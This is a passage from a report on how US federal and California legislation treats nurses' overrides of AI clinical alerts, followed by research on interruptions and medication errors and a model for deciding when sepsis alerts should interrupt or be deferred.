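A clinician could also sue over retaliation in federal court, even if she had signed an arbitration agreement. The court could award lost pay, up to three times her actual damages, or a fixed sum of $5,000 to $20,000 for each time the employer punished her for an override. For retaliation against someone who complained or exercised a right under the bill, the fixed sum would be $10,000 to $100,000. A nurse couldn't sue her hospital for failing to adopt the policy, but she could complain to the Office for Civil Rights. Her state's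 attorney general could also take up the case.

Retaliation is often hard to prove because employers can usually point to some failing by the employee. For complaints to the Department of Labor, the bill uses the burdens of proof from a whistleblower statute for airline workers. Under that statute, the employee has to show that the protected act contributed to the punishment. The employer then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same anyway.

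### AB 1979

Published summaries of AB 1979 differ on what it requires. Holland & Knight writes that hospitals, clinics and physicians must take reasonable steps to ensure that a licensed provider exercises independent judgment whenever an AI output informs care. According to the California Hospital Association's *AB 1979* (2026), the professional must retain the ability to exercise that judgment. A nurse who accepts every alert without thinking still has that ability, so only the first reading would require a hospital to address automation bias.

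Which professionals the law protects is also open to argument. A hospital could let only physicians override alerts and claim that a licensed professional still makes the final decision. But the association's summary refers to professionals' judgment "in their care of a patient", and nurses care for patients too. KALW's *This bill could put limits on AI in healthcare* (2026) described the bill as giving the final say to a doctor or nurse.

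AB 1979 also prohibits providers from letting AI independently perform clinical functions that the law reserves for licensed professionals, or using AI to direct unlicensed staff in performing them. World Journal's *加州新法 禁AI獨立執行醫療任務 須確保由專業人員判斷決策*, a Chinese-language article that relays reporting by the Mercury News, gives ordering tests and prescribing as examples. Scheduling, appointment reminders and similar administrative work are exempt.

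This part of the law matters most for orders that take effect without a signature. If a California hospital let an AI score order blood tests automatically, as sepsis alerts do at Munson Healthcare, a regulator could ask which licensed person had ordered them. The hospital's best answer would probably be that the tests were ordered under a standing protocol and the score only identified the patients who qualified. Nobody has tested that answer under AB 1979, and it would be stronger if a nurse confirmed that the patient met the protocol's conditions before anyone drew blood.

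The ban on directing unlicensed staff could also affect alerts. An alert with instructions for a nursing assistant to assess a patient for sepsis would be risky because assessment is a nurse's job, but instructions to repeat a set of vital signs would probably be acceptable.

It is unclear whether the law prohibits anything that hospitals now do. According to World Journal, neither the California Nurses Association, the union that sponsored the bill, nor a spokesman for Assembly Member Mia Bonta, who wrote it, offered an example. The article does mention a July complaint in which another union, the National Union of Healthcare Workers, alleged that Kaiser Permanente used an algorithm to recommend levels of care for mental health patients without a licensed clinician overseeing it. Kaiser's spokeswoman did not respond to questions about the complaint but said that clinicians, not AI, make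 its care decisions.

KALW reported that hospital groups, health plans and technology companies opposed the bill because they thought its definition of AI could cover tools already regulated and widely used. The hospital association now lists itself as neutral on the amended version. The California Medical Association, which represents 50,000 physicians, also became neutral after Bonta narrowed the wording. Their neutrality suggests that hospitals and physicians can accept the law as it stands, perhaps because they expect it to change little.

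AB 1979 may now be too narrow to cover all sepsis alerts. It applies to "an artificial intelligence system" that aids decisions about diagnosis, treatment or the timing of care. AB 2575 defined AI as a system that can infer from its input how to generate outputs, and a regulator might well read AB 1979 the same way. An older alert that follows a fixed rule arguably doesn't infer anything, so it could fall outside the law even though a nurse gets the same pop-up and has the same reasons to doubt it.

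A violation of AB 1979 counts as unprofessional conduct, and the Medical Board of California and the other professional boards enforce the law. A board can discipline a licence holder, but a nurse fired over an override needs someone who can order her employer to reinstate her, and Holland & Knight's summary of the law mentions no such remedy. California separately forbids hospitals to retaliate against staff who complain about the quality of care, so a nurse who reports a bad alert as a hazard may be better protected than one who only dismisses it.

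Another statute, SB 503, takes effect on the same day and may help hospitals judge the AI systems they have bought. It requires developers to give hospitals documentation on a system's intended uses, foreseeable risks, training data and performance. Hospitals must monitor for bias, such as an alert that misses more sepsis in one racial group than in another, and take reasonable steps to reduce it. Nurses will see the documentation only if their hospital shares it.

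### AB 2575 and the veto

Assembly Member Liz Ortega introduced AB 2575 in February 2026, and legislators amended it nine times before passing it on August 31. In an early California Legislature analysis, the bill also dealt with employers using technology to replace workers' professional judgment. According to a later analysis (California Legislature, 2026), the April version required hospitals to notify everyone who used a clinical AI system that workers were authorized to override it. Hospitals had to give this notice 90 days before first using a system and again before any material change to it, according to the Legislature's May analysis.

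In June, Ortega replaced the notice with a weaker duty. The June 18 text of the California Legislature's *AB 2575* (2026) would have required hospitals to give staff, on request, an inventory of their clinical AI systems and a summary of how each system worked, what research or data lay behind it and how well it performed. The final version that reached the governor, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 2575* (2026), required neither and dealt only with retaliation and liability.

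The final text barred employers from retaliating against a worker "based solely on" her overriding or relying on an AI output. She still had to meet the standard of care, meaning the care that a reasonably careful professional would give. Late amendments also kept her duty to follow the employer's written policies, except policies that required her to accept an AI output or not override it. Without that exception, a hospital could have avoided the ban on retaliation by making its sepsis protocol mandatory.

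The nurses' union also sponsored this bill. National Nurses United, its national affiliate, said an earlier version affirmed health workers' right to override AI "without fear of retaliation". When both bills passed, National Nurses United said they would protect patients and hold corporations accountable for the AI they use.

The California Hospital Association's *Vote NO on AB 2575* (2026), a letter to state senators from hospitals, physicians and health plans, argued that the bill gave workers "unrestrained authority" to override AI without review or supervision, and let them disregard information that might save a patient's life. The letter also argued that a hospital could face liability for correcting a clinician's error through peer review or discipline. Its objection that hospitals would have to fill in forms designed for modern AI when their software was much older no longer applies,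 because legislators removed the disclosure duties.

The objection about discipline is harder to dismiss. Suppose a nurse overrides a correct sepsis alert without looking at the patient, who then goes into shock. If the hospital disciplined her for failing to assess him, she could claim it was punishing her for the override. Under the final text, the Labor Commissioner, the state official who handles workers' complaints, could have considered the hospital's evidence that it disciplined her for failing in another duty. A hospital with a record of what she did and didn't check would have had a good case.

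After the veto, the California Hospital Association's *AB 2575* (2026) described the bill as forbidding adverse action against a worker "even when a patient is harmed". This is partly right, because harm to a patient would not by itself have removed the worker's protection, but it omits the word "solely" and the duties that the bill preserved.

According to Holland & Knight, Newsom objected that the "solely based on" standard was impractical as a test of evidence and that the Labor Commissioner lacked the medical expertise to judge clinical standards of care. He praised the bill's aims and urged the Legislature to return to the subject.

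Both sides have some reason to take the first objection seriously. A hospital that fires a nurse over an override can usually also cite a late chart entry or a relative's complaint, so that the override is not the only reason. Read strictly, the standard would therefore have protected very few nurses, while a loose reading could have turned any discipline that followed an override into a dispute about motive. The federal bill's test, whether the override contributed to the punishment, would be easier for a nurse to meet, but hospitals would dislike it even more.

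The final text was meant to address the second objection. Under it, the commissioner did not have to decide whether the worker had met the standard of care, and the commissioner's findings would not determine a malpractice suit or action against a licence. But it is hard to tell whether a hospital punished an override or poor care without forming some view of the care. A new bill could let the commissioner ask the nursing board for an opinion on the care, but a nurse who has lost her income would then wait longer for an answer. The Department of Labor would face much the same difficulty under the federal bill.

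Unions took the veto calmly. Johnson (2026) reports in *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* that the governor signed seven of the nine AI bills unions had campaigned for. Lorena Gonzalez, president of the California Labor Federation, welcomed the result but said work remained "especially to regulate AI in healthcare".

### Records of overrides

Hospitals can use override logs to check their AI systems, but managers can also use them against nurses. The federal bill would require hospital policies to prohibit sharing override data, including audit logs and metadata, on a particular professional or on any group whose members others could reasonably identify. The hospital could still review how well the system performs. It could presumably share the override rate for a large department, but the rate for a night shift of three nurses would probably identify them.

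The bill does not define "sharing", so it is unclear whether a manager opening the log for her own ward would count. Hospitals would need to settle this in their policies, because nurses who expect their manager to read the log may avoid the override button.

The ban has two exceptions. A hospital may tell a patient, or the patient's representative, about a decision in that patient's care. Override data may also be used in a civil, criminal or administrative case about malpractice, negligence or another violation of law. A jury could therefore see a nurse's overrides even though her hospital could not circulate them.

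California's AB 1979 has no equivalent, but another new statute, SB 947, limits how employers can use software that evaluates staff. Holland & Knight explains that from July 1, 2027, employers cannot discipline or dismiss someone based on software output alone. A person must corroborate the decision with other evidence, such as a supervisor's review or the employee's work. If a hospital used a program that scored nurses on how they answered alerts, it could not fire a nurse for a low score alone. The law covers software that scores, classifies or recommends, so it might not cover a plain list of overrides that a manager reads herself.

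### Liability for a wrong decision

A rule against retaliation protects a nurse from her employer but not from a patient's lawsuit. The federal bill expressly preserves malpractice and negligence claims over care a professional provides by overriding an AI output, and AB 2575 would not have changed the standard of care.

If a nurse overrides a correct alert and the patient is harmed, a court would ask whether a reasonably careful nurse would have done the same with the information she had. The court would consider the alert, and also her reasons for overriding it if someone can find them later. Adam Hart could have pointed to his patient's dialysis catheter as his reason. A nurse who clicked "no infection suspected" and wrote nothing would have to reconstruct her thinking months or years afterwards.

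Existing California law, as summarised in the text of AB 2575, bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI from arguing in their defence that it caused the harm autonomously. A nurse who follows a wrong alert therefore can't simply blame the software, and neither can the hospital or the developer.

Developers may, however, have another defence in superseding cause, a later event that breaks the link between a defendant's conduct and the harm, so that the defendant is not liable. A developer whose model wrongly flagged a patient could argue that the nurse's failure to override the flag was such an event. AB 2575 would have removed that argument for anyone who developed, modified, selected or deployed the system, except in malpractice suits against individual clinicians.

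Defendants could still have argued comparative fault, in which a court divides the blame. Suppose a developer and a nurse are the only ones at fault, the harm comes to $1 million, and a jury puts 30% of the blame on the nurse. The developer would owe at least $700,000. If the jury instead found a superseding cause, the developer would owe nothing.

Because of the veto, developers in California can still raise the defence. It may not succeed, since courts generally reserve it for events a defendant could not reasonably have foreseen. The experiments by Morey's team and by Jabbour and colleagues make it easy to foresee that clinicians may accept wrong AI outputs.

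A hospital has less to gain from the argument than a developer because it is usually liable for the negligence of nurses it employs, even if it blames them. Holland & Knight thinks the bar on the argument limits a key way for AI vendors to shift liability to clinicians. A hospital buying a sepsis system should therefore check what the contract says about the vendor blaming hospital staff.

### Deferring and interrupting

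Neither the federal bill nor AB 2575 contains a rule on when an alert may interrupt a nurse, and Holland & Knight's account of AB 1979 mentions none. Nothing in these texts would prevent a hospital from sending pop-ups throughout every medication round.

These provisions have more bearing on how a nurse can respond to an alert. A pop-up that she could close only by placing the order would conflict with the federal bill's right to a timely override. A California hospital would also struggle to present it as a reasonable step to protect independent judgment. Ochsner's "disregard protocol" button lets the nurse decline a lactate order. The professional boards would have to decide whether wording that discourages her from using the button would satisfy AB 1979.

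Deferring an alert has weaker protection than overriding one. Under the federal bill's definition, a nurse who leaves a sepsis alert for ten minutes while she finishes giving another patient insulin hasn't overridden it, because she hasn't decided against it. AB 2575 would have protected overriding and relying on an output, and she has done neither. If her hospital disciplined her for the delay, she would have to argue that waiting was a decision contrary to the alert. That argument might work if the alert called for immediate action, but many alerts have no deadline.

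A hospital that wants nurses to be able to defer alerts therefore has to state in its own policy that they may do so and how long an alert may wait. The AI committee in the federal bill could advise on both rules. Unions can also bargain over them, and the bill would leave in force any terms they negotiate.

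## How interruptions cause errors, and which moments are worst

Hospitals writing their own rules on interruptions have very little evidence about AI alerts, so they have to rely mostly on psychology laboratory studies and studies of nurses interrupted by other people.

### Losing one's place

Suppose a nurse is setting up an infusion. She has to hang the bag, close the clamp on the old line, open the clamp on the new one, enter the rate and volume, and press start. She has just closed the first clamp when a colleague asks her a question. She answers and turns back to the pump.

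Li, Magrabi and Coiera, in *A systematic review of the psychological literature on interruption*, examined 63 experiments on people who, like the nurse, were interrupted during a task. One theory they use is that every goal in memory has a level of activation, and the most active goal directs what a person does. While the nurse deals with the question, her goal of opening the second clamp becomes less active. To resume, she needs a cue to reactivate it. In a practised routine each step is the cue for the next, so closing one clamp normally leads her to open the other. The question interrupts that sequence, and she has to work out from the equipment where she had got to.

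Psychologists call the time this takes the resumption lag. If she misjudges her place, she may repeat or skip a step, and people are most likely to skip a step immediately after an interruption. She may also never return to the task, because she has to remember to do so and often nothing prompts her. Li and colleagues cite a study in which emergency doctors failed to return to 19% of their interrupted tasks.

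In *Opportune moments for task interruptions* (2025), students made six quick judgments about digits, such as whether a digit was odd or even, always in the same order. On some runs, a letter-sorting task interrupted them for two or four seconds, which is less time than most people would need to read a sepsis alert. Straight after an interruption, they chose the wrong step 7.3% of the time, compared with 1.5% at the same point in an uninterrupted run. They were no more likely than usual to choose the right step but do it wrongly.

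When the students resumed, they could see the order of the steps on the screen, but nothing marked how far they had got. A checklist has the same weakness if nurses don't tick off each step as they finish it.

### Which interruptions do more damage

An interruption does more harm when the person is already holding a lot in mind. Li and colleagues give the example of a prescriber entering a complex chemotherapy protocol, where a slip could be fatal.

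Interruptions are also riskier when they resemble the task they interrupt. If a nurse documenting care for one patient has to stop and complete the same form for another, she may afterwards recall the wrong goal and mix up the two patients' information. A question about ward policy would carry less risk. By the same logic, an alert listing one patient's pulse and blood pressure comes at a bad time if the nurse is entering another patient's.

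The review also found that interruptions cause less trouble when they use a different sense from the main task, so a doctor studying an X-ray should cope better with a phone call than with an electronic order. That would favour sounds over pop-ups for nurses who are charting, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. Bailey and Konstan (2006), in *On the need for attention-aware systems*, describe a flight-deck study in which pilots made more errors when interruptions were auditory or used a different sense from the task. Li and colleagues seem to cite the same study as evidence for switching senses.

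Researchers agree more that people cope well with interruptions when they have some control over when to respond, and Li and colleagues report that even feeling in control helps. A few seconds' notice may help too. Trafton, Altmann and colleagues (2003) proposed that, between a phone ringing and the conversation starting, people commit to memory what they were doing. Hodgetts and Jones (2003) found that people returned to a computer puzzle faster after an interruption if they had a short time to prepare for it.

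### Between steps or in the middle of one

A breakpoint is a natural pause between tasks, or between the steps of a task, at which an interruption is less disruptive. Bailey and Konstan tested the idea with 50 people who did short tasks on a computer, such as adding numbers or answering questions about a passage. Participants also had to deal with pop-up items, either a news summary or a decision about shares. These appeared partway through a task for half the participants and between tasks for the other half.

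Both groups did the same work and differed only in when they were interrupted. The people interrupted partway through made twice as many errors as the other group and took 3% to 27% longer on the main tasks. They were also more annoyed, and their anxiety rose twice as much.

Iqbal and Bailey (2005), in *Investigating the Effectiveness of Mental Workload as a Predictor of Opportune Moments*, looked for good moments to interrupt someone during a task. They had already measured people's pupils, which widen with mental effort, to find the points of lowest and highest workload in three office tasks. They then interrupted 12 people at those points and at random ones, with a window that covered their work. In the document-editing task, the best moment was after the last edit and before saving, and the worst was after the person had placed the cursor but before they typed the change.

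People took an average of 2.06 seconds to resume their task after an interruption at the best moments, 6.69 seconds at the worst and 5.66 seconds at random ones. The difference between random and worst moments was not statistically significant, so software that ignores what the user is doing may be about as disruptive as software that always picks the worst moment. The good moments were usually a few seconds away from the bad ones, so a system would not have to hold a message for long.

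Iqbal and Bailey tested only twelve people and measured delay and annoyance but not errors. An experimenter watched each screen and triggered the interruptions by hand, so the study did not test whether software could find the right moments by itself.

Later work suggests that some pauses are better than others for interruptions, and that designers can guess wrong about which. The students in *Opportune moments for task interruptions* tended to group the six steps of their task into two sets of three. The researchers expected an interruption between the sets to do the least harm, but it did about as much harm as one after the first step. Students were slowest to resume when one step of the first set remained. If nurses behave the same way, a bad moment for an alert would be when a nurse has checked the drug and the patient and has only to give the dose. But the differences were at most about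 0.15 seconds, and the students were only sorting digits. An earlier experiment described in the paper also found that well-timed interruptions reduced annoyance without speeding up resumption.

### Drug rounds in two Sydney hospitals

The best-known study of real nurses is *Association of interruptions with an increased risk and severity of medication administration errors* (Westbrook, Woods and colleagues, 2010). Observers followed 98 nurses on six wards as they prepared and gave 4,271 medicines to 720 patients. The researchers then compared the observers' records with the patients' medication charts and counted clinical errors, such as a wrong dose, separately from procedural failures, such as poor sterile technique.

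Nurses were interrupted during 53.1% of medication administrations. They made at least one clinical error in 25.3% of administrations without an interruption and in 38.9% of those with three. The estimated risk of a major error was 2.3% with no interruption and 4.7% with four. More experienced nurses did not make fewer clinical errors, although Li and colleagues found in laboratory work that practice at a task helps people resume it after an interruption.

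Overall, the 2,266 interrupted administrations had a clinical error rate of 24.7%, slightly below the rate for uninterrupted ones. The rate rose at three interruptions, which happened in only about 175 administrations. The researchers' statistical analysis, which allowed for differences between hospitals and nurses, also linked each interruption to a 12.7% increase in clinical errors. A single interruption may do little harm, or differences between wards may hide its effect in the raw figures.

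Almost half the drug administrations with a clinical error (507 of 1,067) were not interrupted, so a ward that eliminated interruptions would still have a serious problem with drug errors.

The study also can't prove that interruptions caused the extra errors, because the interruptions weren't randomly assigned. An infusion takes longer to prepare than a tablet, which gives colleagues more time to interrupt and the nurse more chances to make a mistake. When a patient is getting worse, the nurse faces more questions and more difficult medication work. An error could also cause an interruption, for example if a nurse who has picked up the wrong drug stops to ask for help. Adjusting for differences between hospitals and between nurses doesn't rule out any of these explanations.

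### Chemotherapy in a simulator

An experiment can deal with them because the researchers decide who gets interrupted. Prakash, Koczmara and colleagues (2014), in *Mitigating errors caused by interruptions during medication verification and administration*, built a mock chemotherapy unit in Toronto with real equipment, coloured water for drugs, and actors as patients, relatives and staff. Eighteen chemotherapy nurses each did seven tasks with and without interruptions. In the five checking tasks, the researchers planted a mistake, such as a syringe 5 millilitres short, and recorded whether the nurse noticed. About two months later, 19 nurses faced the same interruptions with safeguards in place.

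| Task | Nurses who erred, uninterrupted | Interrupted | Interrupted, with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking the drug name | 17% | 33% | 21% |
| Checking the dose | 22% | 22% | 5% |
| Checking the patient's identity | 39% | 33% | 32% |
| Checking the volume in a syringe | 50% | 89% | 58% |
| Checking the volume set on a portable pump | 56% | 94% | 58% |
| Injecting a drug by hand over a set time | 44% | 89% | 32% |
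| Programming a pump and starting the infusion | 0% | 39% | 5% |

Interruptions increased errors in the last four tasks, and the safeguards reduced them. Neither effect was statistically significant in the first three tasks. Prakash and colleagues suggest that nurses are more vigilant about a drug's name and dose than about other details on the label.

Interruptions impaired tasks including the two that most require nurses to keep track of time or steps. The injection had to be given over several minutes, typically six to ten, and interrupted nurses lost track of the time. Programming the pump involved the sequence of bags, clamps and settings described earlier, and possible errors included forgetting to start the infusion.

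The safeguard for the injection was a silent timer with a coloured display that shrank as time passed. For the pump, the researchers marked a no-interruption zone, added a light that came on when a nurse stood there, put up reminder signs and asked nurses to say the settings aloud. For most of the checks, nurses worked in a transparent booth and used a redesigned order screen that required each check and showed which ones remained.

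The actors interrupted just as often in the second round, so these measures worked without reducing interruptions. The measures may have helped nurses recover their place, or they may have made the tasks easier in general. With the timer, 32% of interrupted nurses got the injection wrong, compared with 44% of uninterrupted nurses without it. Prakash and colleagues did not test the measures on uninterrupted nurses, which would have helped separate the two explanations.

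The groups were small, the nurses knew researchers were watching, and planted mistakes were far more common than real ones would be, so the percentages can't be used to estimate error rates on a ward. But the results show that interruptions can cause errors in some tasks, which the Sydney study could not establish.

### Vests, posters and a lit sign

In 2011 the French health authority recommended that nurses wear a "do not interrupt" vest on drug rounds to prevent errors. Berdot, Vilfaillot and colleagues (2021) tested the vest in 29 units of four French hospitals in *Effectiveness of a 'do not interrupt' vest intervention to reduce medication errors*. They randomly assigned whole units either to use the vest, with a poster at the entrance explaining it, or to carry on as usual.

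Nurses made errors with 7.09% of doses in the units with vests and 6.23% in the others, a difference that could be due to chance. Nurses in the vest units wore the vest for 90% of the observed doses, so low use doesn't explain the result. The trial was large enough to detect a 45% fall in errors, but it could have missed a small benefit.

The vests did not clearly reduce interruptions either. During the trial, 15.0% of doses in the vest units involved an interruption, against 20.8% in the other units, but the gap had been wider before nurses started wearing the vests (13.4% against 23.8%). The trial therefore doesn't show whether fewer interruptions would mean fewer errors. It does suggest that a message on a nurse's back is a weak way to prevent interruptions. In a survey of 29 nurses who had used the vest, more than a quarter thought it had increased interruptions.

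Berdot and colleagues also found no link between interruptions and errors. During the trial period, nurses made errors with 6.9% of interrupted doses and 6.5% of uninterrupted ones. This may not contradict the Sydney study, because the French nurses were interrupted much less often. Their interrupted doses involved only about 1.2 interruptions on average, while in Sydney the raw error rate was clearly higher only for doses with three interruptions.

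Other attempts have had more success at reducing interruptions. *Effectiveness of a 'Do not interrupt' bundled intervention to reduce interruptions* (Westbrook, Li and colleagues, 2017) reports a randomised trial on eight wards in Adelaide. Berdot and colleagues report that the interruption rate fell from 56% to 38% on the wards that used the bundle and from 59% to 57% on the others. The trial did not measure errors, and Westbrook and colleagues questioned whether a reduction of that size would be worth the cost. The review *Assessing the Effectiveness of Interventions Implemented by Nurses to Reduce Medication Administration Errors* describes a trial in which interruptions fell from 17.3 to 9.1 per drug round. In another trial it describes, recall cards for nurses and a cross-check of medication charts at handoff made no significant difference to missed doses.

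A do-not-disturb signal used only during risky tasks may work better than a vest worn for the whole round. Sasangohar (2015), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Interruptions Experienced by Intensive Care Unit Nurses*, gave nurses in one intensive care room a switch that lit a "Do Not Disturb Please!" sign outside. During tasks in which an error would be severe, nurses in that room had fewer interruptions than nurses in other rooms, and none about personal matters. Colleagues could see from the sign that the nurse was doing something risky at that moment, whereas a vest looks the same whether she is handing over a paracetamol tablet or programming a pump.

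Do-not-interrupt vests and signs don't stop pop-up alerts. But hospitals can program alerts to wait, unlike interruptions from colleagues or worried relatives.

### Busy hours and useful interruptions

In *Interruptions of nurses' activities and patient safety*, Monteiro, Avelar and Pedreira (2015) reviewed 29 papers and found that nurses were interrupted 0.4 to 13.9 times an hour, most often in children's units. Interruptions were most common while nurses were caring directly for patients, giving medicines or completing documentation.

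For *Nurses' Work Interruptions and Responses* (Hong and Lee, 2025), observers followed 11 nurses on two Korean wards for about 180 hours in total. The nurses were interrupted 11.2 times an hour on one ward and 9.3 on the other. About a third of the interruptions came during medication work, partly because it took up more of the nurses' time than any other kind of care. The figure therefore doesn't prove that medication work is interrupted more often per minute than other work.

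Earlier research that Hong and Lee cite found that interruptions peak around the times nurses report to one another, including handoff, and are less frequent between 12 and 4 o'clock on both day and night shifts, when nurses have fewer tasks. Hong and Lee did not observe night shifts themselves. An alert during handoff therefore adds to an already high number of interruptions while nurses are trying to pass on what they know about every patient.

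The interrupted nurses did both tasks at once about half the time, and in just over a third of cases they dropped the original task for the new one. When someone interrupted them while they were recording care, they nearly always tried to do both.

Many of these interruptions help patients. A colleague may need urgent help, or may have noticed something the nurse needs to know before she gives the next dose. Hong and Lee add that patients sometimes tell a nurse things they have not told a doctor, if she lets them interrupt. A ban on interruptions can suppress these helpful ones too. Berdot and colleagues cite a study in which surgical patients said that nurses' red tabards had discouraged them from speaking up about urgent matters.

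It is hard to measure how often interruptions help. Monteiro and colleagues report studies in which about 90% of interruptions had a negative consequence, but delay and lost concentration count as negative, and nearly any interruption causes one or the other. A nurse can lose her concentration and still be glad that someone told her about a patient's falling blood pressure. A correct sepsis alert can also be both disruptive and useful, so the hospital has to weigh the harm of interrupting a nurse against the harm of waiting.

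Some interruptions help nobody, such as those caused by missing supplies or equipment, and a hospital can reduce them without asking anyone to talk less. Monteiro and colleagues cite a study that counted 43 interruptions to a nurse in ten hours, 23% of which came from operational failures like these.

### From colleagues to pop-ups

None of the studies above measured how many drug errors AI alerts cause, and a hospital can't calculate this from the ward studies, which mostly counted interruptions by people, phones and equipment. The memory mechanism should still apply to AI alerts, because a nurse's memory of a goal fades whether the interruption comes from a colleague or a computer. The experiments on breakpoints used on-screen windows much like an interruptive alert, but the participants were not nurses and their mistakes could not harm a patient.

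In some ways an alert is likely to be a worse interruption than a colleague. Sasangohar found that staff interrupted nurses about personal matters more often during low-risk tasks, which suggests that people look at what a nurse is doing before they speak. A pop-up triggered by opening a chart, like COMPOSER's, appears without any such check. It tends to arrive when the nurse intends to do something but has not yet done it. This resembles the worst moment Iqbal and Bailey found for interrupting document editing, when the cursor was in place but nothing had been typed.

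Nurses also have fewer ways to handle a pop-up than other interruptions. Monteiro and colleagues describe four ways a nurse can respond to an interruption during drug rounds: switch to the new task, do both, first do something that will help her resume, or refuse to be interrupted. If a pop-up covers the chart and won't close until she answers, she can only switch. It also hides the half-finished entry that would have reminded her where she was.

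Software could make up for some of this by reminding nurses which step they were on, which a colleague who interrupts them rarely does. Li and colleagues suggest that a system could highlight the user's last action after a period of inactivity, and the order screen in the chemotherapy experiment showed nurses which checks remained.

The evidence on phones is thinner. In the chemotherapy experiment, the nurses took a work call only while checking a dose, a task in which interruptions made no difference. But the call came with three other interruptions, and 18 nurses are too few to show that phones are harmless. A ringtone gives the nurse a moment to prepare, as Trafton and colleagues proposed, but she still has to look away from her work to read an alert sent as a text message.

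Sasangohar's laboratory study comes closest to the situation of a nurse facing alerts on a screen. Thirty intensive care nurses entered medication orders on a computer and were interrupted partway. Some interruptions consisted of two tasks in a row, while in others the second task interrupted the first. Nurses resumed the original order more slowly and less accurately when the second task had interrupted the first.

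A sepsis alert can start a chain like that. A nurse opens a chart to record a dose she has just given, and a pop-up prompts her to message the doctor and repeat the patient's vital signs. While she is taking the blood pressure, the doctor calls back with questions. When she hangs up, she has to remember to finish the vital signs and then record the dose. If she forgets to record it, the next nurse to open the chart may give the dose again.

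## Deciding which alerts interrupt, whom they reach and how long they can wait

If a hospital holds a sepsis alert until the nurse has finished giving another patient a dose, it protects the patient getting the dose, but the delay may harm the patient the alert is about if he really has sepsis. A hospital can settle this trade-off in advance for each kind of alert, so that nurses don't have to work it out while giving a dose.

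An alert can go into one of three classes. Some alerts interrupt the nurse at once. Others wait for her next breakpoint, up to a deferral limit, which is the longest an alert may wait before she must answer it or it passes to someone else. The rest go into a list, which someone must be assigned to read at set times so that alerts aren't missed.

### The break-even wait

Let p be the chance that an alert is right, h the harm that each minute of delay does to the patient if it is right, and C the extra harm of interrupting the nurse now instead of at her next breakpoint. Delay harms the flagged patient only if the alert is right, so waiting w minutes does p × h × w of harm on average. Waiting is better as long as this is less than C, which means w must be shorter than C/(p × h).

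Suppose C is 8 and h is 1, in invented units. The break-even wait for a breakpoint is then 160 minutes for an alert with a 5% chance of being right, 40 minutes at 20%, and 10 minutes at 80%.

Only the ratio of C to h matters, and it is measured in minutes. Setting C at 8 and h at 1 means that interrupting a nurse mid-task does as much harm as an eight-minute delay for a patient who is truly deteriorating. Senior nurses and physicians can debate whether eight minutes is right, but they would have no basis for estimating "units of harm".

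An example ward has 30 patients and six nurses on each of two 12-hour shifts. Its sepsis system sends 12 alerts a day, with p at 0.2, so four in five alerts are false. Each nurse has five patients and gets one alert per shift on average, which means she gets a correct one about every fifth shift.

If all 12 alerts interrupted nurses mid-task, the interruptions would cause 12 × 8 = 96 units of harm a day. If all 12 waited ten minutes for a breakpoint, the delays would cause 12 × 0.2 × 10 = 24 units. If they waited an hour, the delays would cause 144 units, so the ward would do better to interrupt.

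To sort its alerts, a hospital can compare the break-even wait for each kind with how long its nurses usually take to reach a breakpoint. Suppose that they usually take about ten minutes and that the charge nurse reads the list every four hours. With C still at 8, three kinds of alert might sort like this:

| Kind of alert (all values invented) | p | h | Break-even wait | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
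| Very high score and falling blood pressure | 0.8 | 4 | 2.5 minutes | Interrupt now |
| Score above the usual threshold | 0.2 | 1 | 40 minutes | Wait for a breakpoint |
| Score just under the threshold | 0.05 | 0.5 | 320 minutes | List |

The hospital needs a separate p for each row, because a system's average can hide large differences. *Outlier detection for patient monitoring and alerting* (Hauskrecht, Batal and colleagues, 2012) tested software that flagged unusual treatment decisions after heart surgery, such as a missing drug. Critical care experts reviewed 222 of its alerts. The share that were true ranged from 25% to 66% and was highest for the most unusual decisions. Those alerts concerned possible errors by clinicians, not deterioration, but a hospital can do the same calculation for sepsis scores by grouping past alerts into score bands and counting how many in each band were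 right.

An alert can also be right without telling the team anything new. If they have already started treatment, delaying the alert does no harm, so p should count only alerts that are both right and new. This can make a big difference. According to *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, the Epic Sepsis Model reportedly identified 87% of high-risk patients, but that fell to 63% when researchers used only data from before clinicians suspected sepsis, and to 53% when they used only data from before clinicians ordered a blood culture.

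### Bounded deferral

The break-even calculation depends on when the nurse will next reach a breakpoint, which usually nobody knows. Microsoft researchers addressed the same problem for office email with a method they called bounded deferral. Software holds a message until the user is free or a set maximum wait has passed, whichever comes first.

In *Balancing Awareness and Interruption*, Horvitz, Apacible and Subramani (2005) used computer logs from 113 colleagues to examine how long people stay busy. The colleagues had set their own rules for what counted as busy, based on the program they were using and whether they were in conversation. The 4,803 busy periods lasted 43 seconds on average, and most ended within a minute or two.

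Horvitz and colleagues then used a week of email from two volunteers to calculate what effect a four-minute limit would have had. Alerts arriving at busy moments would have fallen from 20 to 4 for one volunteer and from 80 to none for the other. A nurse preparing an infusion or helping in a resuscitation stays busy for much longer than 43 seconds, so a hospital would have to measure how long its own nurses stay busy before using any of these figures.

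In a companion paper, Achlioptas and Horvitz (2005), in *Principles of Bounded Deferral for Balancing Information Awareness with Interruption*, worked out the best maximum wait mathematically. In their main model, a busy person becomes free at random, at an average rate of λ per minute, so the average wait is 1/λ minutes. Write f(t) for the harm done by a delay of t minutes, and f′(t) for the harm added by one more minute at that point. Extending the limit slightly beyond t changes the expected total harm at the rate

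e^(−λt) × (f′(t) − λC).

The factor e^(−λt) is the chance that the person is still busy at time t. The bracket is the harm from another minute's delay minus the benefit, which is the chance that the person becomes free in that minute and the interruption is avoided. Extending the limit helps while the bracket is negative.

For an alert whose harm grows steadily, f′(t) is always p × h. The bracket then never changes sign, so the software should either interrupt at once or wait until the nurse is free, however long that takes. Waiting is better if the average wait for a breakpoint is shorter than C/(p × h), and interrupting is better if it is longer.

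That result is awkward for a hospital that wants to write a 40-minute limit into its policy, but it depends on the assumption that a nurse who has been busy for half an hour is as likely to finish in the next minute as one who has just started. On a ward, a nurse who hasn't paused for half an hour is probably in the middle of a long task. The longer she has been busy, the longer the remaining wait is likely to be, so a limit makes sense.

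A cruder argument for using C/(p × h) as the limit doesn't require knowing when breakpoints come. On the example ward, if the nurse becomes free within 40 minutes, waiting was the right choice. If she doesn't, the delay has caused 0.2 × 40, or 8 units of harm, and the interruption at the end causes another 8. The total of 16 is twice the harm of interrupting at once. So with this limit the harm is never more than double that of the best choice in hindsight, while with no limit it could be far more.

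### Where the formula breaks down

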